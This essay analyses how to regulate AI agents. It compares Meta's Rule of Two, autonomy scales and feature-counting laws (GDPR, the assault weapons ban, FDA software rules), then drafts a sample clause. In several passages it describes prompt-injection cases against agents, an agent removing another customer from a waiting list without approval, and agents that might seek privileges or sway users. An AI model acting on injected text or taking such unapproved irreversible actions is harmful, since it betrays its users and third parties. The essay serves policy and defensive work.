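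Anthropic's data on Claude Code show the same thing happening gradually. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some were watching the work instead of approving each step. These figures predate the switch to auto mode as the default, which replaced many human approvals at once.

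The table compares how two changes affect the results of the tests, assuming that the assessor ignores approval steps when counting properties, as recommended earlier.

| Test | Can an extra tool raise the result? | Can removing a person's approval raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Yes, if the tool adds a property | No |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Yes, on actions | Yes, on consulting a person |
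| Interface's levels | Yes, through access | Yes, through control |
| ASTELD's autonomy axis | No, tools have their own axis | Yes |

The scales disagree about whether an agent's reach is part of its autonomy. On all of them, though, an agent can move up when people stop approving its actions, even if it still has the same number of properties.

### Four agents compared

Suppose that four agents run on the same model, so that capability plays no part in the comparison.

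- A mail assistant receives one instruction: reply to this message and attach the figures from last month's email. It reads the message, searches the mailbox, sends the reply and stops.
- A coding agent works on a company's production systems from evening until morning. It reads only vetted material, and nobody is awake to watch it.
- A personal agent reads its owner's mail and the web, and it can send messages and change files. Its owner has chosen "allow always" and left it running.
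- A memo assistant summarises a confidential internal memo on request and displays the summary as plain text.

| Agent | Properties | Time without a person | User's role | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | A, B, C-send | 20 seconds | Operator | Needs supervision |
| Coding agent | B, C-change | 12 hours | Observer | May run unsupervised |
| Personal agent | A, B, C-send, C-change | Days | Observer | Needs supervision |
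| Memo assistant | B | 10 seconds | Operator | May run unsupervised |

Counting permissions doesn't reliably measure autonomy. It would rate the mail assistant as more autonomous than a program that rewrites production systems all night. A regulator could miss this problem by looking only at agents like the personal agent and the memo assistant, because permissions and autonomy are both high in one and both low in the other.

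The Rule of Two still correctly flags the mail assistant, because an injection needs only one tool call to succeed and 20 seconds is enough time to make one. A regulator who relied on an autonomy scale would probably not have flagged it.

The table's entry for the mail assistant's user is debatable. He is an operator in that he planned the task and chose the attachment, but he doesn't see the reply before it goes out, so someone else could call him an observer for those 20 seconds. The five roles don't include a measure of time that would settle this.

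Permissions and autonomy do not always seem to go together in real use either. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a system was still working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user who had asked for them averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, although access to such records clearly gives an agent B. The ratings are Claude's estimates, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

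### The case for permissions as a proxy

A combination of permissions may be a poor measure of autonomy but still the best one available if regulators can't observe autonomy itself. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, made a version of this argument in Common Dreams in September 2026. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition. Tsipursky expects that if rules depend on benchmark scores or a threshold of human-level performance, developers will argue about definitions for years while deployment continues. "Authority is easier to observe", he writes, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database, execute code or start a transaction.

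His argument is about definitions of intelligence, but much of it applies to autonomy too. An inspector can check an agent's permissions before it starts work, but some of its autonomy appears only in use. A developer who certifies an agent at a low level of autonomy can't stop a customer from clicking "allow always" the next day, unless the product removes that option.

Even the company that runs an agent's model may be unable to tell how autonomous the agent is. Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, so it can't tell how long their agents work alone. An agent that seems to act independently may also have a person reviewing its output later, where Anthropic doesn't see it. Running time is a doubtful measure even when the company can record it, because a better model may finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous.

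Whether an agent needs approval can also be a poor indicator of its risk. Feng and colleagues compare an observer-level agent that can earn money on its own with an approver-level agent that can do so after one click from its user, and they judge the risks to be similar. The trial with planted commands described earlier suggests that people often approve actions without much thought. Permissions, by contrast, limit the damage an agent can do even when nobody is paying attention, so the calculator agent could not delete a file however long it ran unwatched.

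### The case against

Some evidence counts against the claim that access is easier to observe. In the study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers independently scored the ten AutoGen applications. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65 for how often an application consults a person and 0.30 for the actions it can take, the lowest of the five attributes. Cihon and colleagues explain that the possible actions are hard to trace because developers add their own tools or combine several frameworks.

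Ten applications are a small sample, and kappa tends to be low when most cases get the same score. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, but seven of the ten got the highest score for not consulting a person, so uneven scores are unlikely to explain the whole difference in kappa. Answering a yes-or-no question about one named database would probably be easier than rating everything an agent can do on a three-step scale. Yet in several of the incidents without an attacker, even the people in charge were wrong about what their agents could reach.

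Tsipursky's argument also supports a different list of permissions from Meta's. His examples are credentials, code execution, network access, deploying software and spending money, which belong mainly under B or C. He doesn't include untrusted input, since it isn't a form of authority. Like Meta with its three properties, he uses authority to decide when safeguards are required. The more authority an agent has, the more approval, logging and isolation he wants the law to require. He doesn't claim that authority measures how independently the agent is acting.

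The larger problem is that Meta chose A, B and C to deal with prompt injection. For that purpose, it doesn't matter how long the agent runs or who plans its work. An agent that sends one email is classified the same way as one that sends email for a month. An agent that follows a developer's fixed list of steps can have the same properties as one that receives a vague goal and decides everything else itself, although most people would call only the second highly autonomous.

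The count also describes only the access an agent has on the day of the assessment, not whether it will seek more by using a password it finds or exploiting a flaw. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Tsipursky himself wants evaluators to test whether agents seek greater privileges or carry on after a task has changed, which implies that regulators need more than a list of current permissions.

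A law that defined autonomy by the three properties would reward the wrong changes. A developer could filter an agent's input, which removes property A, and then extend its unsupervised runs from ten minutes to ten days. The law would treat the agent as less autonomous, even though it would actually be far more autonomous because it would work for much longer with nobody there to catch its mistakes.

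Regulators also need a proxy less than the observability argument implies, because part of an agent's autonomy is as visible as its permissions. AutoGen's human-input setting and OpenClaw's "allow always" are both stored choices that an inspector can read. A regulator can therefore ask which outward actions an agent can take and, separately, which of them it can take without a person's approval. The second answer changes when a user changes the setting, but an inventory of permissions also goes out of date when a user installs a tool. Logs can show which approvals people gave and how long the agent ran between them, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those people understood what they were approving.

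## Laws that count features and how they have worked

A regulator who can inspect an agent's permissions and approval settings still has to decide what kind of legal test to apply. One option is a bright-line rule, which applies whenever stated facts are present. Another is to require owners to take reasonable precautions and judge afterwards whether they did. Lawmakers and officials have tried tests based on combinations of features in at least three fields: personal data, guns and medical software.

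### Rules and standards

Lawyers call the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that a rule typically takes more effort to create, because someone has to work out in advance how fast is too fast. A standard takes more effort to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would call excessive, and the court has to decide again in each case.

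Lawmakers write a rule only once, so rules are more worthwhile when similar cases come up often. If cases are rare or very different from each other, lawmakers would spend much of their effort on situations that never arise, and a standard takes less work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard but saves $500 each time someone applies it. The rule also misjudges an extra 5% of cases at $4,000 per mistake, which adds an average of $200 per case. The net saving is $300 per case, so the rule recovers its extra writing cost after about 6,700 cases. In general, a rule is cheaper than a standard over N cases if N(s − e) > K, where s is the saving per case before errors, e is the extra cost of errors per case and K is the extra cost of writing the rule.

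If the rule instead gives the wrong result in more than one case in eight, the errors cost more than the $500 it saves, and the rule isn't worthwhile however many cases it covers. This can happen because the cases vary too much, or gradually, as people redesign their products to fall just outside the rule. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intended when they can cheaply find out what the law requires, but the same knowledge helps anyone who wants to get around it.

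Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how detailed a law should be. Lawmakers could set different speed limits for fog, darkness and heavy traffic. Such a law would still be a rule and would misclassify fewer drivers, but drivers would find it harder to learn.

### Two of nine criteria in European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires some organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they use personal data. The assessment describes the planned processing, evaluates whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. The duty applies if the processing is "likely to result in a high risk", which is a standard. The GDPR gives three examples but does not limit the duty to them.

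The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) made this standard easier to apply. The Working Party, an advisory body on data protection, listed nine criteria:

- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- processing on a large scale
- matching or combining datasets
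- data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
- innovative use of technology
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service

Processing that meets two of these criteria requires an assessment "in most cases". The organisation applies the test itself before it starts processing. If it wrongly skips the assessment, the national authority can fine it up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

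The Working Party's own examples show why it wrote "in most cases":

| Processing | Criteria met | Assessment likely required? |
|---|---|---|
| National credit rating or fraud database | 4 | Yes |
| Hospital's genetic and health records | 3 | Yes |
| Company monitoring its employees' computer use | 2 | Yes |
| Individual doctor's patient records | 2 | No |
| Online magazine's mailing list | 1 | No |

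A family doctor and a hospital both process sensitive data about vulnerable people, but only the hospital does so on a large scale. A strict limit of two criteria would have put every family doctor under the same duty as a hospital. In theory, it would also have covered nearly every other case, since 502 of the 512 possible combinations of the nine criteria include at least two.

An organisation may decide that meeting one criterion is enough to require an assessment. Meeting two creates a presumption of high risk. If the organisation still sees no high risk, it must justify and document that conclusion and record the views of its data protection officer. The Working Party recommends doing the assessment when it is unclear whether one is required.

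The Working Party also treats a higher count as a sign of higher risk "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt". An organisation can't avoid an assessment by promising safeguards, because the assessment is where someone checks them. This is similar to marking which properties an agent has without taking its approval steps into account.

National authorities had to add their own lists of processing that needs an assessment, and could also list processing that doesn't. The Working Party offered its criteria as a basis and suggested that authorities might list any processing of biometric data or children's data. PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?* reports that many authorities used the nine criteria to write more specific guidance focused on national concerns. A law firm's survey, *National DPIA blacklists* (2020), still gave two criteria as the usual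 threshold for an assessment three years later. The Working Party had hoped for a common European list, but an organisation active in several countries had to check the national ones too.

Organisations have little reason to redesign a product to avoid this test, because meeting it leads to an assessment, not a ban. They are more likely to argue that a criterion doesn't apply. They can dispute "large scale", for example, because the GDPR doesn't define it and the Working Party lists factors such as the number of people and the duration but gives no figures. The German blog datenschutz notizen objected that some criteria had such unclear limits that most processing would require an assessment. The law firm RPC's *Article 29 Working Party adopts guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessments* called the two-criteria test a "rule of thumb", which fairly describes its legal force.

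The Working Party revised the guidelines once, six months after adopting them. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has since drafted a template for the assessment. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) went out for public consultation in March 2026.

### Two of five features on American rifles

In September 1994, the United States Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of "semiautomatic assault weapons" for ten years. A semi-automatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The statute, reproduced by the gun-control group Giffords, named certain guns and their "copies or duplicates", then added a test for other models. A semi-automatic rifle was banned if it could accept a detachable magazine and had at least two of these features:

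- a folding or telescoping stock
- a protruding pistol grip
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a threaded barrel made to take one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists of features. Makers had to apply the test before they produced a gun. ATF, the federal firearms bureau, identified 118 models and variations that met the definition.

Gun makers soon sold legal substitutes for banned weapons. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) describes how Intratec replaced its banned TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most, with the AB-10, short for "after ban". The AB-10 had no threaded barrel or barrel shroud but was otherwise identical, and it accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. Colt sold a version of its banned AR-15 rifle without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. It still had a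 pistol grip, which was legal because the ban allowed one such feature.

Supporters of the ban argued that pistol grips help a shooter control a gun during rapid fire, while opponents argued that the listed features also serve lawful owners. Koper and colleagues concluded that the features had little to do with how the guns operated. They considered the large magazine arguably the most important feature of most assault weapons, because it lets someone fire many shots without reloading. Congress separately banned most new magazines that held more than ten rounds.

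A stricter count would not have solved the problem. ATF had applied a separate test to imported rifles since 1989, disqualifying any rifle with even one of several military features. Foreign makers responded with rifles that had none of those features but still accepted magazines made for military rifles such as the AK-47. In 1998 the government stopped imports of another 58 models by adding the feature that mattered, the ability to accept those magazines, to the disqualifying list.

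An earlier draft of the bill also covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, which would have let officials judge whether a new model was too similar to a banned one. Legislators dropped this phrase while amending the bill to broaden its support. Federal officials then applied the remaining words, "copies or duplicates", mainly to exact copies.

Koper and colleagues studied the ban's effect on crime in six cities. Assault weapons had accounted for about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, according to most studies, and their share fell by 17% to 72% afterwards. Most of the decline was in assault pistols. The researchers found no clear decline for assault rifles, though crimes with them were rare and the legal substitutes made the figures harder to interpret. In the four cities with data on magazines, steady or rising use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline through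 at least the late 1990s.

The ban reduced the use of the guns on its list, but Koper and colleagues could not clearly credit it with any of the fall in gun violence. They expected that renewing it would have small effects at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

The features test was only partly responsible for this. The law exempted guns and magazines made before it took effect, which left more than 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million large magazines in circulation. Importers added almost five million more pre-ban magazines by 2000, so even a perfect definition would have worked slowly. Koper and colleagues thought it too early for a final verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* records that the ban expired on schedule in September 2004.

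### All four criteria for clinical software

Hospitals use software that helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. In the United States, such software may count as a medical device, and its maker may then need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. A law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts a software function that meets all four of these criteria, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains them:

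1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

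The developer applies the test first, and the FDA can take action if it disagrees. Software must meet every criterion to be exempt, so a developer whose software fails two must fix both. A gun maker, by contrast, could sell a rifle with two listed features after removing just one.

In the FDA's examples, changing one detail of a product can change whether the agency actively oversees it. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The software would remain under FDA oversight if it instead predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data with no established relevance. Software that summarises a radiologist's written findings can stay outside active oversight, but not if it also analyses the scan.

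Even with these examples, some of the criteria require judgement. A single blood glucose result is medical information and readings from a continuous monitor are a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between them.

The fourth criterion depends on whether a professional has enough time and information to disagree with the software. The FDA does not consider it met for urgent decisions, because people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. The agency therefore doesn't treat a doctor's presence alone as proof of independent review.

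The main dispute has been over software that offers only one recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced an artificial choice into tools even when only one option made sense. A developer could comply by adding an inferior treatment to the list. Like removing a bayonet mount, this would not make the product safer, but it could also make the software worse.

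In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, call this the most consequential change in the guidance. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the third criterion, but it has chosen not to enforce the rules in these cases. It could reverse that policy without new legislation.

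Lawyers disagree about how far the revision went. The FDA removed automation and urgency from its discussion of the third criterion, but both factors remain under the fourth, and software has to meet all four to escape regulation. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* infers from the removal that more software can now escape. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) more accurately concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

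The FDA can revise its guidance quickly because the guidance isn't binding. It published one version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency issued the first version without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of that size. A developer who designs a product around the examples in the guidance therefore takes some risk that those examples will change.

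Developers do design products to fall outside these laws. The law firm Katten advises in its *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. Following this advice is not necessarily evasion, since making the reasoning easier to check serves the purpose of the criterion.

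### When the bright line was worth its errors

Rifles were well suited to a rule in Kaplow's sense. A factory makes thousands of identical guns, and anyone can see whether one has a bayonet mount. The ban was easy to apply, but the listed features were also easy to remove, so makers could keep producing guns that the ban wrongly allowed. Writing a rule for a frequent, uniform case is worth the effort only if that effort goes into choosing the right features.

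Uses of personal data are just as frequent but vary more. The Working Party compromised by using the count to decide ordinary cases and requiring written reasons for the others. This still avoids much of the work of judging each case individually, as long as most organisations don't need to argue about their result.

Clinical software varies so much that the FDA needs dozens of examples to explain four criteria. The fourth is a standard, even though it appears on a list. A law that lists features isn't a bright-line rule if people need judgement to decide whether each feature is present. Deciding whether an agent has Property A also takes judgement when the agent reads an internal wiki or mail from colleagues.

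Kaplow's analysis therefore supports counting properties most strongly for mass-market agents, because one decision about a mail assistant's standard configuration can cover thousands of users. The case for counting is weaker when one laboratory builds an agent for one experiment, and a regulator would probably do better to examine that particular system.

### Conditions to check for agents

Only the gun law comes with a measured effect on the harm it was meant to reduce. The record of the other two mainly concerns whether people could apply the test and whether it sorted cases sensibly, which is a weaker kind of success. Together, the three laws suggest six conditions for a useful count:

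1. **The listed features are necessary for the harm.** Take an agent that can cause the harm, remove one listed property and repeat the attack or mistake. If the harm still occurs, the list contains the wrong property or leaves out another route.
2. **A cheap redesign can't restore the danger.** Pay a developer to make a restricted agent comply while keeping as much of its function as possible, then test what it can still do. The developer should be free to rename tools, split the work between agents and use any permitted address.
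3. **Different people reach the same answer before the agent goes into use.** Give two assessors the same agents and compare their marks. Where they disagree, write paired examples like the FDA's, in which one changed detail changes the result.
4. **Someone can correct wrong results in both directions.** Assemble agents that the count plainly misjudges, including dangerous ones below the threshold. Check whether the exceptions fix these cases, who has to give written reasons, and whether anyone outside the company reads them.
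5. **There are enough similar cases.** Review a random sample of agents in full and compare the verdicts with the count. Estimate the cost of the errors and of the reviews that the count would save, separately for standard products and custom systems.
6. **The rule reaches existing systems and someone can update it.** Find out how many agents already in use would be exempt, and for how long. Then time how long the responsible body takes to add a newly discovered route for sending data out, including any public consultation, and compare that with how quickly developers can adopt the route.

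## Drafting a combination rule for agents and testing it on cases

Lawmakers who want a combination rule for agents have almost no existing rules to copy. As of October 2026, none of the main official texts on agents from the United States, the European Union and Australia used a combination of permissions as a legal trigger. Exceptions may exist elsewhere, such as in American state law or in China. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts almost 150 AI laws that American states enacted in 2025 alone, and *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) mentions a new Chinese policy on agents.

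### Official texts in late 2026

The closest text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies tell organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice is stricter than the Rule of Two, because it would rule out nearly every agent with property B, even one that only summarises its owner's mail. But organisations face no penalty for ignoring it.

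Some of the agencies' recommendations use the same reasoning as a combination rule. They want developers to divide work between separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and to require a person's approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also warn that analysing each component alone is not enough, because security risks often emerge from interactions between components. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments. The agencies blame excessive privileges, misplaced trust and weak identity checks, but they don't specify which of the agent's powers the company should have kept apart.

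When the American agency CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it presented restricted access as a way of "limiting agent autonomy", which blurs the distinction between what an agent can reach and how far it acts alone. The guidance itself is clearer, since it recommends increasing access and autonomy in stages and testing agents at different levels of autonomy. A lawmaker who borrowed CISA's phrase could restrict an agent's access, believing that this would keep a person involved.

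The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so it probably covers a spam filter that learned from examples as well as an agent that works alone for days. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category under the Act, and its existing definitions already cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

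Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk even if it could only show its ranking to a recruiter, while a personal mail assistant with all three properties probably would not. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the eight areas and August 2028 for products.

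An agent's abilities matter more directly in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk, which gives its maker extra duties, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can decide the designation. But the Commission is judging the model, whereas A, B and C depend on what someone has connected to it.

The US standards institute NIST (2026) asked for information on agent security in January. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the most common requests in the replies. They include least privilege, narrowly scoped credentials, a layer of ordinary software that enforces policy, and more human oversight where the risk is higher, but not a combination rule. In February NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative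 as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

NIST also plans "control overlays" for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. These overlays would be a good place to try out a combination rule, because organisations that already follow the catalogue could adopt the rule without waiting for legislation.

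### Aguirre's three-part test

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the most dangerous AI systems combine high autonomy, high generality (competence across many kinds of task) and high intelligence (skill at those tasks). He thinks people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins very well and does nothing else. He proposes legislation with requirements that get stricter with the number of these properties a system has. Developers of systems with all three would also face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

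The proposal resembles the Rule of Two in form, but Aguirre wants to prevent humanity from losing control of AI, while Meta wants to prevent outsiders from taking control of an agent. An agent that runs on a very capable model and does scientific research alone for weeks could be strong in all three of Aguirre's qualities. If it has no private data and can't act outside a sandbox, it has at most property A of the Rule of Two. A mail assistant that runs on a small, weak model may be strong in none of Aguirre's qualities, but an attacker can still use it to steal the contents of an inbox.

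Aguirre's qualities are also matters of degree, so a law based on them needs a threshold for each. He would add limits on the computing power used to train and run models, which is easier to measure. A government worried about both dangers would need one law limiting how powerful and independent a system may be and another limiting what its users may connect it to.

### Which systems the rule covers

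An ordinary spam filter reads mail from strangers, has access to the whole mailbox and can move or delete messages, so it has A, B and C-change. A web browser opens pages that anyone can write, stores passwords and submits forms, so it has A, B and C-send. A law that applied to any software with the three properties would require supervision of most of the world's computers, so the law has to state what kind of system it covers.

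*Agent Security RFI*, a reply to NIST's request for information, distinguishes traditional software, which "executes predefined instructions", from agents, which interpret their inputs and select their own actions. A drafter can turn this distinction into a test by defining an agent as software in which a language model chooses which tools to use. This definition excludes a spam filter that scores each message and always moves the high-scoring ones. The drawback is that it also excludes any future agent built on another kind of model. Replacing "language model" with "AI" would cover those agents, but it would also cover robot vacuum cleaners.

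The next choice is the unit to which the rule applies:

- **The model.** Few companies make the leading models, so a regulator can find them easily. But a model has no permissions until someone connects it to tools.
- **The product as sold.** One decision can cover thousands of users, and the vendor can change the default settings for all of them. The decision becomes unreliable when users add their own tools.
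- **The agent as configured.** This is the most accurate unit for injection, but there are far too many configurations for a regulator to inspect each one.
- **A group of linked agents.** This prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by dividing the properties between agents. Someone has to trace the links, and a careless definition of "linked" would make a whole company one agent.

The Commission has faced the same problem. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft treats several systems as one if each system's output influences decisions, for example when agents supply data to a decision-making system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on two tacit assumptions, that people can draw a boundary around a system when they deploy it and that the system's risks then stay fairly stable.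 Neither assumption holds for an agent whose user adds a connector every week.

The configured agent seems the best unit for the law to regulate, provided the law also counts what reaches that agent through other agents and stored files. The duties should fall on more than one party. Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. The vendor is best placed to prevent harm from an unsafe default setting. If a company later adds a tool, the company is better placed, since the vendor may never learn of the addition.

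### Defining the three properties

For property A, a drafter can list sources, such as web pages and incoming mail, or describe who could have written the material. A list is easier to apply, but it would have missed the customer's support ticket in the ServiceNow case unless someone had thought to include tickets. A description such as "material from anyone not entitled to instruct the agent" covers new sources without being updated, but applying it to internal documents takes more judgement, so it needs worked examples.

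For property B, the law could use existing privacy law's definition of personal data. Businesses already know that definition, but it covers a person's name on a public website and excludes a company's source code. The term "private data" is closer to the rule's purpose but more open to dispute. A drafter could limit disputes by stating that mailboxes, customer records, access keys and unpublished business documents always count.

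C-send is easier to define, but the law should name web requests and images explicitly because people forget them.

C-change needs a threshold. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is the easiest to test, because an assessor can make a change and try to undo it. It also covers harms that look minor in dollar terms. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A threshold of, say, $1,000 would probably have allowed that action. Commenting on the incident in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to have a human review and approve such agents' actions.

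### A count or a list of forbidden sets

A count is easier to remember, but a list is more selective, as the earlier comparison showed. A list is also easier to amend. If researchers discover a new dangerous combination, a regulator can add it without changing the result for agents that lack it, while lowering the limit in a count affects agents of every kind. A list is better for a law, which has to work in disputed cases.

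### The consequence

The same trigger can lead to very different duties, as this table shows.

| Consequence | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stops the harm before it occurs | Bans ordinary mail assistants |
| Supervision | Lets people keep using the agent | People often approve dangerous actions |
| Audit before use | Outsiders test whether the safeguards work | Expensive for custom agents, and soon out of date |
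| Registration | Cheap, and shows a regulator how many such agents exist | Prevents nothing by itself |
| Presumption of liability | Lets owners choose the cheapest effective safeguard | Applies only after someone discovers the harm |

Under a presumption of liability, a court assumes that the owner is responsible for a loss unless he proves otherwise. This works well for harm that victims notice, such as a deleted database, but poorly for stolen data, because a victim may never learn of the theft or be able to trace it to an agent. Mandatory reporting would help. In Common Dreams, Tsipursky proposes that companies report serious incidents within a set time, with enough technical evidence for independent investigators to work out what the system did and which permissions it had.

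The more often the trigger is wrong, the milder the consequence should be. Label matching produces many false alarms, so a prohibition based on labels alone would block a lot of harmless agents. A duty to supervise is a more proportionate default, and an audit makes sense for a product with millions of users. The law should define supervision as approval of the exact message or change, since Dongol's examples show that looser approvals can fail. It should also let a regulator accept other safeguards, such as a flow tracker, once outsiders have tested them.

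### Exemptions

Private individuals and security researchers have a reasonable claim to an exemption. Private individuals can't be expected to draw up an inventory, so the law could bind only businesses. It would then not cover a person who installs a free agent and clicks "allow always", even though his mail contains other people's secrets. Security researchers need to run dangerous combinations to study them. An exemption for research should require isolation that someone has tested, because OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their test agents could not reach the internet.

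Owners of existing systems will also ask for time to comply. The AI Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after a set date, with separate deadlines for systems that public authorities use. A similar exemption for agents would lead to disputes over whether adding a mail connector is a significant change. A drafter can avoid these disputes by giving every owner the same transition period, perhaps a year, and exempting no one permanently.

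### Proof

A declaration is the easiest form of proof to provide, and it works when owners are honest and understand their systems. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising and examples promote those uses. Similarly, a vendor that advertises a mail connector should not escape a combination rule by telling customers not to connect private mail.

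A configuration file is better evidence because it records which tools and approval settings are active. It can still mislead. PocketOS's token, for example, allowed far more than its owner thought. An inspector can find such errors with the simple tests described earlier, but a regulator would have the resources to test only a sample of agents.

Logs record what an agent did, so they can prove that it has a property but not that it lacks one. An agent may have been able to send mail for a year without ever doing so. Logs are most useful for checking supervision, since they can record who approved which message. The six agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, so that an agent can't alter the record of its own actions. They also acknowledge that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

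A reasonable scheme would require each owner to keep a declaration and the configuration file, and let a regulator inspect without notice. Owners of agents that rely on supervision should also keep the approval logs.

### The review date

Meta's rule applies "until" models can reliably resist injection, so a law based on it needs a procedure for deciding when that condition is met. A fixed expiry date is simple, but nobody knows whether or when the problem will be solved. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a news report that OpenAI thinks injection may never be "solved" for browser agents. A law without any review could leave people approving messages long after the approvals had stopped being useful. One model is the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission has to review every year and can amend, under certain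 conditions, without a new act of Parliament.

The review should set a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks. If lawmakers will tolerate one successful attack for every 10,000 agents that read the same hostile text, the maximum is 0.01%. By the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success (3 ÷ 0.0001) to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts, far fewer than that. The attacks should also be adaptive, like those of Nasr and colleagues.

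Any relaxation of the rule should apply only to the products that passed, and only to harms that require an attacker. PocketOS lost its database without an attack, so better resistance to injection would not have saved it.

### A sample clause

The following text is an illustration, not a proposal by any government or organisation. It follows most of the choices above but omits the details of proof and review.

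> 1. A business must not supply or use an unsupervised agent that can read material from anyone not entitled to instruct it and can also either
>    (a) read private data and send information to anyone not entitled to it, or
>    (b) make a change outside its session that is hard to undo.
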